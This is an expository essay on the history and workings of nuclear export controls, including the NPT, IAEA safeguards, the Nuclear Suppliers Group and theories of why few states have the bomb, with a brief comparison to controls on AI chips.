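# Nuclear supply controls, threshold states and the comparison with AI chip controls

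## What a nuclear weapon needs and where its supply can be blocked

Nuclear supply controls are the rules by which states that make nuclear technology limit what they sell abroad, to keep buyers from using it to build weapons. Most of the present rules date from after 1974, when India set off a nuclear device. A nuclear weapon needs one ingredient that is very hard to make, only a few kinds of plant can make it, and only a few countries build the equipment for those plants. If those countries refuse to sell, the reasoning goes, others will find a bomb slow and costly to build, or will go without. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1950s and 1960s. People have long disputed how much supply controls contributed to this, and the question has drawn new interest since the United States and some of its allies began to restrict sales of the chips that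 train and run artificial intelligence.

### Fissile material and the two ways to make it

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing it the most difficult step in building a weapon. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first bombs, supports this. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 84 percent of that went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, the sites that made the enriched uranium and the plutonium, while about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

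The Manhattan Project was a crash program that tried several methods at once, so its costs are a poor guide to what a bomb would cost now. But there is, if anything, more reason today for fissile material to cost more than weapon design. Knowledge of how weapons work has been spreading for eighty years, and no government can withdraw it. Every new program still has to make, buy or steal its fissile material, and making it takes large amounts of specialized machinery.

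The two industrial routes to weapons material, enrichment and reprocessing, both start from natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025*, by Frieß, Kütt and colleagues. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium usually has over 90 percent. Most regulations draw the line between "low" and "highly" enriched uranium at 20 percent. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium, which reprocessing separates chemically from the used fuel.

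A state that wants to make its own fissile material needs either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Frieß and colleagues list significant enrichment facilities in 14 countries, nearly all of them using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. They list reprocessing plants in ten countries. Of those ten, Britain has shut its plants down, and Japan, which began building its large plant in 1993, now plans to start it in 2027. Because these plants are rare, a supplier can obstruct a buyer by refusing to sell fissile material, a whole plant or the components for one, or by declining to train the buyer's engineers.

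### The same plants make reactor fuel

The rules for these plants are complicated because the plants also serve civilian nuclear power. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study of how to control atomic energy internationally, concluded that bombs and peaceful nuclear power required "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, 2017). A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can enrich it further for a weapon. Power reactors also consume so much fuel that, Wood and colleagues estimate, a centrifuge plant built to supply just one of them could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

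A country with reactors does not strictly need such a plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) notes that reactor fuel is readily available on the international market, that the world has more enrichment capacity than its reactors use, and that a small program saves money by buying. Burying used fuel is also cheaper than reprocessing it. Wood and colleagues agree that buying fuel is cheaper but doubt that this settles much. Even if enriching at home cost three times the market rate, nuclear electricity would become less than 10 percent more expensive, which a government may reasonably regard as cheap insurance against being cut off. They add that the market has mostly worked between friendly states, and that nobody has yet seen a state supply nuclear fuel to an enemy. A government that wants an enrichment plant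 can therefore always offer a respectable reason that will sometimes be true.

Nuclear power does not necessarily lead to nuclear weapons. Miller compared countries with and without nuclear energy programs and found that those with them were not significantly more likely to pursue a bomb, nor, once they had a weapons program, significantly more likely to succeed. Miller gives political reasons for this. Reactors attract foreign intelligence services and usually come with inspections, so a parallel weapons effort is easier to detect, and a country with a power program has more to lose from sanctions. The shared plants give a state the means to pursue a weapon, but much of the later argument depends on whether the state chooses to use them that way.

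### Safeguards and the significant quantity

Nobody can tell an owner's purpose from the equipment alone, so someone has to monitor how it is used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards do not physically stop diversion. The hope is that inspectors will report missing material early enough for other governments to act, and that the prospect of such a report will deter states from diverting it.

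The effect of safeguards depends heavily on how much of a country inspectors may examine. Under a comprehensive or "full scope" IAEA agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The older kind of agreement covers only specified items, typically an imported reactor and its fuel. India, Israel and Pakistan still have the older kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Such a country can make bomb material at an unlisted plant without breaking its agreement, even if inspectors find everything in order at the imported reactor.

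Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should alarm them. The IAEA's unit for this is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures include an allowance for processing losses and are used to set inspection goals, including how often inspectors must visit. They are often mistaken for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded. The IAEA's figure therefore reflects budget limits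 as well as technical judgment. If it is too high, a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the amount that inspections are designed to detect.

Frieß and colleagues put the separated plutonium under safeguards or other monitoring at about 160 tonnes. That is 20,000 significant quantities, so an accounting error of one part in a thousand would hide 20 of them.

### Atoms for Peace

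Most of these controls came after the reactors did. For eight years after Hiroshima, American policy was secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in effect banned nuclear exports, and the United States also tried to buy up the world's uranium. The Soviet Union and Britain built bombs anyway. On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower announced a nearly opposite policy in the *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give fissile material to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use around the world. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* attributes the change largely to the fear that the Soviet Union would soon offer nuclear help of its own and win a propaganda victory by doing so.

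Congress changed the law in 1954 so that American firms could export to countries that promised not to make weapons. Within a year of the speech, the government had begun training foreign scientists at Argonne, a national laboratory, and had declassified hundreds of studies. By 1962, according to the NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*, it had helped pay for 26 research reactors abroad and given equipment to 19 other nations, and hundreds of foreign students had taken its courses. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States also sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under this and associated programs, and a similar Soviet effort supplied another 11 tons. The American uranium alone amounted to between 200 and 1,000 significant quantities, depending on how highly enriched it was.

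The rules for nuclear sales lagged behind. Washington "ordinarily" required buyers to return used fuel and admit inspectors, but it enforced this loosely, and other sellers asked for less. The IAEA approved its first safeguards document only in January 1961, more than seven years after the speech, and it covered only smaller reactors, their nuclear material and small research facilities. Safeguards for reprocessing plants, which matter far more, came in 1966. In 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, had already warned the State Department that without effective international controls even a country like India "would go into the weapons business" once it had some plutonium. That year the United States sold India ten tons of heavy water for a research reactor that Canada was supplying, and the technology and materials that India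 gathered in this period made its 1974 test possible.

Many people have thought Atoms for Peace was a blunder. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist writing in *Security Studies*, traces the criticism back to the 1960s, when Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter called the separation between the civilian and the military atom "a distinction without much difference". Hymans adds that the program also made it easier for scientists from poorer countries to leave for richer ones, which is unlikely to have helped weapons efforts at home. According to the Arms Control Association article, the aid made it much easier for India and Pakistan to build a bomb, but the program also produced the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the norm against proliferation, and it defeated attempts at diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Both judgments seem right. The damage came less from sharing itself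 than from setting the conditions afterwards, because a supplier that has already delivered a reactor and trained the people to run it is in a weak position to ask for new terms.

### The bargain of 1968

The conditions came in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature on July 1, 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts full-scope safeguards. In return, the treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how for it. It also obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.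 Wood and colleagues observed in 2008 that none of the original nuclear powers had disarmed and that the promised help had been "less than forthcoming". They added that even many states that oppose nuclear weapons had come to resent the rules.

The important clause for exporters is Article III.2. Each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. The clause puts a condition on sales but forbids none outright, so a party may sell an enrichment plant if inspectors can follow the uranium. It does not list the equipment it covers, and it does not reach goods with ordinary industrial uses that would also serve in such a plant. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary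 events have endangered its supreme interests, and nothing in the text obliges it to return what it bought. The treaty thus calls for suppliers to be both careful and generous, but leaves the balance to them. After India's test, the main suppliers began working out that balance together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### Denying the means or changing the wish

The measures described so far limit what a state can do, but governments have also tried to change what it wants. In *Nuclear Trade Controls*, a 2013 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McGoldrick distinguishes supply-side from demand-side measures. Supply-side measures deny know-how and equipment, on the view that the spread of technology makes the spread of weapons more likely. Demand-side measures, which include security assurances and international norms, address the reasons for wanting a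 bomb, such as fear of a neighbor, domestic politics or national prestige. McGoldrick thinks both approaches have merit. In practice, they can also conflict. A country that depends on foreign fuel and reactor parts stands to lose them if its government is caught working on a weapon, so a supplier may gain more influence over what that government wants by selling to it than by refusing.

Analysts disagree about why so few states have the bomb. Some mainly credit supply controls, because the few countries able to sell the means to build one agreed to limit what they sold. Critics reply that the technology, especially centrifuges, spread anyway, and that the states that tried and failed were held back mostly by their own limited skill and organization. Others credit politics. They argue that promises of protection from stronger allies gave states less reason to want a bomb and the threat of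 sanctions discouraged them from pursuing one, so governments gave up programs they might have finished.

Officials and researchers have proposed treating AI chips as the fissile material of AI, because the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply. Algorithms spread through papers and people's knowledge, much as weapon physics did after 1945, and a government has little hope of stopping them at the border. Chips are easier to control because customs officers can count them and the advanced ones come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines that even fewer companies can build. But like enrichment plants, chips have both civilian and military uses, and those that could train a model for a foreign army are the same ones that a business buys to run its customer service.

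## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group was built and how its rules work

Article III.2 of the NPT left exporters to work out which equipment it covered, and a government that insisted on safeguards could lose the sale to one that did not. Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle both problems. The group, which became the Zangger Committee, drew up a list of items that the IAEA published in September 1974. It is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country.

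The committee's terms for selling to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT were modest. According to the committee's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the buyer had to keep the material out of nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought, and re-export it only to states that also accepted safeguards. It did not have to accept full-scope safeguards. The list also left out know-how, which Article III.2 does not mention. The committee drew its authority from a treaty that France, a leading exporter, refused to sign. American officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the list if France sold the same items without safeguards.

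The Zangger Committee has 39 members and last amended its list in November 2025, but after 1974 the important bargaining took place elsewhere.

### Kissinger's small meeting

India's test of May 18, 1974 persuaded Washington that the committee was not enough. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, had been dismissive of the NPT until then, and *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) presents him as a slightly reluctant founder of the group. In August 1974 he told the State Department's staff that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries ought to share the work. The staff offered him a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the discreet meeting. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West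 Germany and the Soviet Union, which was not yet a major exporter but had been careful about what it sold.

France was the hardest country to persuade. West Germany would join only if France did, and Japan was unlikely to join without them. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being isolated as the other six governments pressed them to change policy. In April 1975 Kissinger gave them written assurances that the group would decide everything by consensus, that no decision would apply to contracts already signed, and that meetings would be confidential. The seven governments met in London a week later. The group would probably not have formed without those assurances, but they have caused problems for its members ever since.

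### Why France blocked full-scope safeguards

The seven agreed on most things within the year. Their guidelines of November 1975 required the buyer's government to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, to guard them physically, and to keep uranium from any imported enrichment plant below 20 percent uranium-235 unless the supplier consented. The new trigger list built on Zangger's and added know-how, including how to run a centrifuge plant.

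The seven suppliers could not agree on how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should be open to inspectors. Canada, with support from Britain and the United States, wanted every sale to require full-scope safeguards. By September 1975 the British thought that four of the seven supported this and that two more would go along if France did. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based largely on British archives, traces France's refusal to its position on the NPT. France regarded the treaty as discriminatory, and its officials were nervous about departing from President de Gaulle's independent line. The NPT requires full-scope safeguards of its non-nuclear members, so demanding them from every customer would have meant enforcing on others a treaty that France itself had rejected. France also opposed a nuclear version of CoCom, the allied committee in which any member could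 veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

To get around this, Britain proposed a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards too. Inspections would then spread through a country's industry without any reference to the NPT. The Americans doubted that this would work but hoped the French would dislike it enough to accept a compromise. Kissinger had promised not to isolate France, so he stayed out of the dispute. Canada gave way, and the suppliers adopted guidelines that required safeguards only on what they sold. France agreed to consider broader safeguards later.

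George Vest, the American official who had handled the talks, reported that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. The guidelines also did not cover dual-use goods.

### Thirteen years without a full meeting

By 1977 the group had fifteen members. Jimmy Carter, the new American president, cared much more about proliferation than Kissinger had, and the United States pressed for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still refused, and France talked of leaving. At their meeting of September 20 and 21, 1977, the members agreed to publish the guidelines, partly to calm talk of a "secret cartel". The IAEA issued them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, the number they still have. The full group did not meet again until March 1991.

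West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep meeting. Stewart attributes the halt to French and American priorities at the time. The French thought developing countries would see another meeting as the suppliers ganging up. Carter was mainly concerned about reprocessing, and Washington had already obtained what it most wanted from France, the cancellation of a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. Washington had also started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which gave everyone a reason to wait. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass".

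In Stewart's view the pause did harm, because Pakistan was by then buying unlisted centrifuge parts in Europe and the suppliers had no forum for agreeing on a response. Britain had to ask other governments one by one to stop the sales, and controls spread slowly and unevenly. This is plausible, but British officials might well have avoided the group even if it had been meeting. Stewart's own evidence shows that in 1978 they were wary of raising Pakistan with the Soviet Union, a member of the group, because they feared it would exploit the matter politically. They also knew that France preferred informal approaches.

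### The settlement of 1992

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 brought the suppliers back together. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had used dual-use imports, which the guidelines did not cover, to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. The discovery does not fully explain how quickly the members then agreed. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said that the problem "was not suddenly discovered", and that the Gulf War mainly supplied the political support.

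On full-scope safeguards, the main change was in France's position. France decided in 1991 to join the NPT and did so in August 1992. With the Cold War over, de Gaulle's objection made less sense, and staying outside the treaty was hurting France's credibility on disarmament. Once France had accepted the treaty, it had no reason to resist the treaty's inspections, and by March 1991 it had told the other suppliers that it was ready to change its position. The others also had less to lose from a common rule than before. The United States had required full-scope safeguards by law since 1978 and Germany had adopted the same policy, so the rule would mostly bind their competitors.

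In Warsaw in April 1992, the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for reactor safety and existing contracts. The dispute over this condition had lasted seventeen years. It ended about a year after the members resumed meeting, because the one government still opposed had changed its position on another issue. The group also adopted a second set of guidelines, with its own control list, for dual-use goods. A working group had drafted them in four meetings over nine months.

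The members have since added to the rules. In 1994 they agreed that, even when a buyer meets every formal condition, a government should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation. In 2004 they adopted a catch-all control for unlisted goods. China joined that year. The group now has 48 members, which it calls "participating governments".

### One export, step by step

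Suppose a manufacturer in a member state wants to sell pumps to a foreign power company. The first step is to decide which list applies. A reactor's main coolant pumps are on the trigger list because they have no other use. Some other pumps, along with certain valves and lasers, are on the dual-use list, which defines items narrowly by their technical characteristics so that ordinary trade can continue. A pump on neither list may still need a license under the catch-all control if officials have reason to think it is meant for a weapons program.

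For trigger-list pumps, the buyer's government must formally assure the seller's government that nobody will use the pumps towards a nuclear explosive, that it will physically protect the plant, and that it will obtain the same assurances from any country to which it passes the pumps on. If the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state, it must also have full-scope safeguards in force. The buyer may not transfer the most sensitive goods, such as heavy water, weapon-usable material and enrichment equipment, to a third country without the original supplier's consent.

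The seller's government then decides alone, under its own licensing law. According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and makes no collective decisions on licenses. It does harmonize the questions that 48 licensing offices ask.

The procedure for exporting dual-use pumps is looser: the buyer has fewer fixed conditions to meet, and officials weigh the risk instead. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a 2025 brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, lists some of the factors they consider, including whether the goods suit the stated use, whether the buyer has been involved in secret procurement, and whether the buyer's country has export controls good enough to prevent diversion.

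If a member government refuses to approve a sale, it sends the other members a denial notice through a secure online system. When the same buyer tries a manufacturer in another member state, that state's officials are supposed to consult the government that refused before they approve the sale. This rule against undercutting is meant to stop buyers from trying one country after another until one approves. But it requires only consultation, so the second government can still approve the sale over the first's objection.

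### What "restraint" means

Since the first guidelines in the 1970s, there has been a separate rule for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which is that suppliers should exercise "restraint" in selling them. The word was vague enough for governments with very different plans to accept. When the first guidelines were being negotiated, West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil sensitive technology, and France had its contract with Pakistan. The United States proposed requiring suppliers to help run any such plant they sold, but the others would accept this only as a recommendation. The United States then lobbied for a long-term "regime of restraint". Most members were receptive, but the West Germans were uneasy because of their deal with Brazil. Members also failed to agree on anything stricter in 1992, and the text that the IAEA published in 2003 still said that suppliers "should exercise restraint",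 which left each government to decide what that meant.

The revision that the IAEA published in July 2011 was the first to set criteria for selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. A supplier should refuse a sale unless the recipient belongs to the NPT, complies with it and has full-scope safeguards. Reitmann notes that the recipient should also have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. For the time being, suppliers may accept a regional inspection system instead, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they have one. Suppliers of enrichment plants should also try to sell them in a form that the buyer can operate but not copy. Under a later version from the IAEA, suppliers should take particular care when several members have denial notices in force against organizations in the buyer's country, so refused dual-use purchases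 now count against a country that wants a whole plant.

The criteria make it harder for a supplier to defend a reckless sale as a matter of judgment, but restraint is still voluntary because the guidelines use "should" throughout. The criteria are also based on a buyer's present conduct, although an enrichment plant lasts for decades and its owner may leave the NPT during that time.

### The cost of consensus

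The group's decisions are not binding in international law. Members promise to put the guidelines into their own legislation. The IAEA sends inspectors to the countries that buy, but nobody checks how well the suppliers apply the guidelines. The group has no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, Germany hosts the website and the United States runs the system for sharing information.

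Between the late 1990s and 2007, Russia used both of the 1992 exceptions to sell nuclear fuel and equipment to India, which did not have full-scope safeguards. Other members objected that the older agreement Russia relied on was only a framework for cooperation, with no definite promise to supply anything, and that Russia had offered too little evidence of a safety problem. In 2004, the year it joined, China invoked an existing agreement with Pakistan to justify supplying reactors there, and other members again objected that it was not a supply agreement. Russia and China both went ahead. The group had no procedure for ruling on whether they had broken the rule, and creating one would have required their consent.

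A binding treaty with majority voting might have stopped these sales, but France in 1975 and China in 2004 probably would not have joined one, and an exporter outside the group has no obligation to explain its sales. The members' inability to change the group's practices may be a more serious problem. The IAEA has long asked to see the denial notices, which would help it work out who is trying to build what, but it has not received them because some members worry about the commercial secrets they contain.

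### The exemption for India

Every member approved the largest departure from the 1992 rule, an exemption for India. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. India had not joined the NPT, had tested weapons again in 1998, and would not accept full-scope safeguards, so the guidelines blocked the plans. The group granted the exemption in September 2008, and members may now sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards.

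In return, India pledged to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian ones, and sign an Additional Protocol. It also pledged to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Members tell one another about the sales to India they approve and regularly discuss the arrangement. The exemption does not override the 2011 criteria, under which a state outside the NPT should not receive enrichment or reprocessing technology.

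Supporters could reasonably say that India would have kept its weapons anyway, and that the bargain brought more of its reactors under inspection and its exports under the guidelines. But the exemption weakened the rule's credibility by giving India access to nuclear trade while it kept its weapons. Every non-nuclear member of the NPT had given up the right to a bomb, and since 1992 the group's members had treated full-scope safeguards as a condition of nuclear trade. Critics also point out that India's civilian and military facilities are not fully separated and that nuclear material still passes between them. The National Security Archive says the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

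India also wants to join the group, whose members have been unable to agree on admitting it since 2008. Supporters argue that its membership would strengthen the system. Opponents, most prominently China, reply that India already follows the guidelines, that one more government would make consensus even harder, and that the group should not admit a nuclear-armed state that has rejected the NPT. The membership criteria do not quite settle the matter, because belonging to the NPT or an equivalent agreement is only one of several factors that members "should" consider. Pakistan wants to join too, and in May 2016 the two countries sent the IAEA declarations, nine days apart, that they would adhere to the guidelines. Pakistan faces the same objection as India and another about its own record of proliferation. Because each member has an effective veto, whichever country joined first could block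 the other.

### A club of haves

As French diplomats predicted in 1975, developing countries have long complained that a few rich states wrote the group's rules in private, applied them to everyone else, and made nuclear technology harder to get despite the NPT's promise to share it. The NPT's review conferences have repeatedly asked suppliers to be more open and not to hamper peaceful programs.

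The records support part of this. The suppliers were trying to prevent proliferation, but they were also protecting their own interests. Britain's stated aims in 1975 included keeping the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state or burdening its industry too heavily. The guidelines of that period applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. In 1992, according to Stewart, the British Ministry of Defence worried that the dual-use rules might make it harder to buy parts for Britain's own bombs.

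It is harder to show that the rules have held back any country's nuclear power program. The group replies in the IAEA circular that cooperation is the principle and refusal the exception, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. It adds that most members are major importers of nuclear goods and give the same assurances as everyone else. Reitmann cites a 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General on undue restrictions, which contained no evidence that export controls were needlessly hindering development. He also cites figures for the European Union, where controls covered about 2 percent of exports in 2022 and led to the refusal of 0.04 percent. Those figures cover every kind of controlled export and leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. The group's claim about which states are refused is more relevant, but outsiders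 can't check it because the denial notices are confidential. Publishing even totals by country would help the group's case. It has published its guidelines since 1978 and now runs a website and holds seminars, but some members resist further openness.

### The group in 2026

Russia, China and the United States are all still members of the group, which continues its technical work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told delegates at the NPT review conference in May that its 2025 plenary had amended the entry for turboexpanders, a kind of industrial turbine, to match their actual operating temperatures. In April, the IAEA had published the changes from the previous three years. In 2024, the members finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice and decided the relevant part of the guidelines needed no change.

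The trigger list is illustrative and covers reactors as a class, along with equipment especially designed for them, so it applies to new designs, including small or unconventional reactors, without an amendment. The dual-use list, by contrast, is definitive and does not cover a new machine or material until all 48 governments have agreed on a description. The experts who draft these entries may also recommend removing one when the goods have become too widely available for controls to be feasible.

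The group is in worse shape politically. Reitmann reports that members share less information as relations between them deteriorate, because few governments want to tell a rival what they know about a smuggling network or how they found out. Denial notices and the rule against undercutting depend on members sharing information. A licensing officer who has not heard that another member refused an export will not know to consult that member, and may approve the same export in good faith.

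In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), an address to the same conference, the chair praised five decades of cooperation and described the members as committed to "addressing global proliferation challenges", but did not name Iran or North Korea. The omission may simply be tact, since the chair speaks for 48 governments and can say only what all of them will accept.

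## The view that limiting suppliers kept the number of nuclear states low

The importance of declining trust among nuclear suppliers depends on how much their cooperation achieved. On one view, it did a great deal to keep the number of nuclear states low, because most governments that wanted a bomb had to buy at least part of what they needed to make one, and from the mid-1970s suppliers stopped competing to sell it. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe makes a detailed case for this view in "Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market" (*International Security*, 2019).

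### Buyers, suppliers and thwarters

Gheorghe studies how a state gets nuclear weapons once it has decided to try, rather than why it wants them. Some buyers in her account want a bomb, while others want to be "hedgers", states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could supply bomb material at short notice but no dedicated weapons program. Suppliers are the governments that export nuclear technology, and she assumes they mainly want market share. She calls the great powers "thwarters" because they want to keep others from getting the bomb and only they are strong enough to restrain the suppliers.

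Competition helps the buyer because every sale one supplier makes is lost to the others. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose four of them to bid against each other in 210 ways (10!/(4!·6!)). Even if the buyer talks to only one supplier, that supplier knows it has competitors. Suppliers respond by cutting prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a weapons program, and by offering larger reactors, which also produce more plutonium. They also relax their conditions, since a supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one that does not.

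A common front among suppliers removes this pressure. If every supplier refuses to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, none loses business by refusing, and if all of them demand full-scope safeguards, the buyer gains nothing by shopping around. Suppliers can still compete to sell reactors, which are not enough on their own to provide bomb material. Gheorghe calls such a front a cartel and thinks it does more than sanctions or military strikes can. A state under sanctions can still buy a plant from a willing seller, and a state that loses a plant to bombing can buy another.

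The great powers have to organize the cartel, but rivalry makes it hard for them to agree on rules or punish cheats, and so does an increase in their number. Gheorghe derives five predictions from this, three of which can be tested on the years from 1945 to 2014.

| Great powers | Expected control of the market | Expected spread of weapons | Period | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, intense rivalry | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–1974 | 7 |
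| Two, mild rivalry | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–1990 | 2 |
| One | Very strong | Plateau | 1991–2014 | 1, offset by South Africa's disarmament |
| Several, mild rivalry | Limited | Moderate rise | None yet | – |
| Several, intense rivalry | Very weak | Sharp rise | None yet | – |

### Tracing the plants to their sellers

Gheorghe tested whether the market changed when the theory predicts, by tracing who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. The sources were in eight languages and included documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. Until 1974, the number of suppliers grew steadily, and they sold enrichment and reprocessing plants with few restrictions. After that, sales of these plants fell sharply, and the few that went ahead came with strict safeguards.

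The number of nuclear states follows the same pattern. A new one appeared about every four years up to 1974, every eight years from then until 1990, and only once in the next 24 years. With so few cases, however, changing one date can change the pattern. Gheorghe counts India from its 1974 test, which India described as a peaceful explosion and which some other researchers do not count. Counting India from its 1998 weapons tests instead gives six, two and two new nuclear states in the three periods, and the total no longer seems to level off after 1990.

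Gheorghe also counts 24 states that, by 2014, had been hedgers or had tried to become hedgers or nuclear powers. Twelve were active between 1975 and 1980, and she thinks many would have succeeded without the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying to become a hedger. This decline is harder to credit to suppliers, because a state drops out of the count whether it gave up because nobody would sell to it or because it no longer felt threatened, and she chose not to study what governments wanted.

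The trade data are also limited to whole plants and leave out components. That suits the 1950s and 1960s, when governments bought complete facilities, but the data omit Pakistan's purchases of centrifuge parts in the late 1970s.

### How India played its suppliers

India is Gheorghe's main example of a buyer in an open market. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru ordered the creation of an atomic energy commission in 1948, and its chairman, the physicist Homi Bhabha, set out to use the rivalry among suppliers. The United States was then refusing to export nuclear knowledge. But it feared that France would capture the Indian market, so it agreed that same year to release research information to India.

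In 1951 India and France signed an agreement on reactor technology. Sarkar, in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, identifies it as the world's first such agreement, two years before Atoms for Peace, and finds that both countries disliked American secrecy. France proposed a five-year programme of joint studies followed by a reactor built under the authority of the French atomic commission. India told other Western suppliers enough about the talks to worry them, and hinted that two more unnamed governments would take part. A British official complained that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain gave India a better design than the French one for its first research reactor, and left India with more control over the reactor.

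Bhabha then did the same with the superpowers. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging another research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow and afterwards would neither confirm nor deny that he had reached a deal there. The Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin visited India in November, and Moscow proposed nuclear cooperation. Indian officials later made sure the Americans heard how generous the Soviet terms were. The United States had already joined Canada in supplying a larger research reactor, CIRUS, in a deal completed in 1956. American firms later built India's first nuclear power station and, according to Gheorghe, played a key role in its first reprocessing plant.

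India refused to put its imports under international safeguards and made separate arrangements with each supplier. It first produced plutonium in 1964. China tested a bomb that October, which gave India a stronger motive for having one. The device that India exploded in May 1974 used plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

The sequence clearly shows that competition got India better terms, but the reprocessing plant fits the theory less well. Gheorghe's evidence that Americans helped with the plant is an account by Roberta Wohlstetter, who says an American firm, Vitro International, changed the design and apparently needed no license. If so, the United States failed to control its own engineers, and it could have fixed that without any other supplier's agreement.

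### Romania's failed attempt

Romania later began a similar effort. It had a Soviet research reactor from the 1950s, but Moscow was reluctant to sell it power reactors and favored Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland. Romania therefore turned to the West, played Britain and France off against each other, and bought a small British research reactor in 1966. In March 1967 its prime minister told the Soviet leadership that Romania had no plans to build nuclear weapons because it could not, and added, "If it could, it probably would." The next month Nicolae Ceaușescu, the party leader, told the head of Israel's Communist Party that Romania had thought of building a bomb jointly with Israel.

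The Soviet Union then offered a power reactor on condition that Romania return the used fuel, which would have left Romania without the plutonium. Romania kept negotiating with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The head of Canada's state reactor company read his own side's proposed terms and asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1976 Canada won a contract for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet one.

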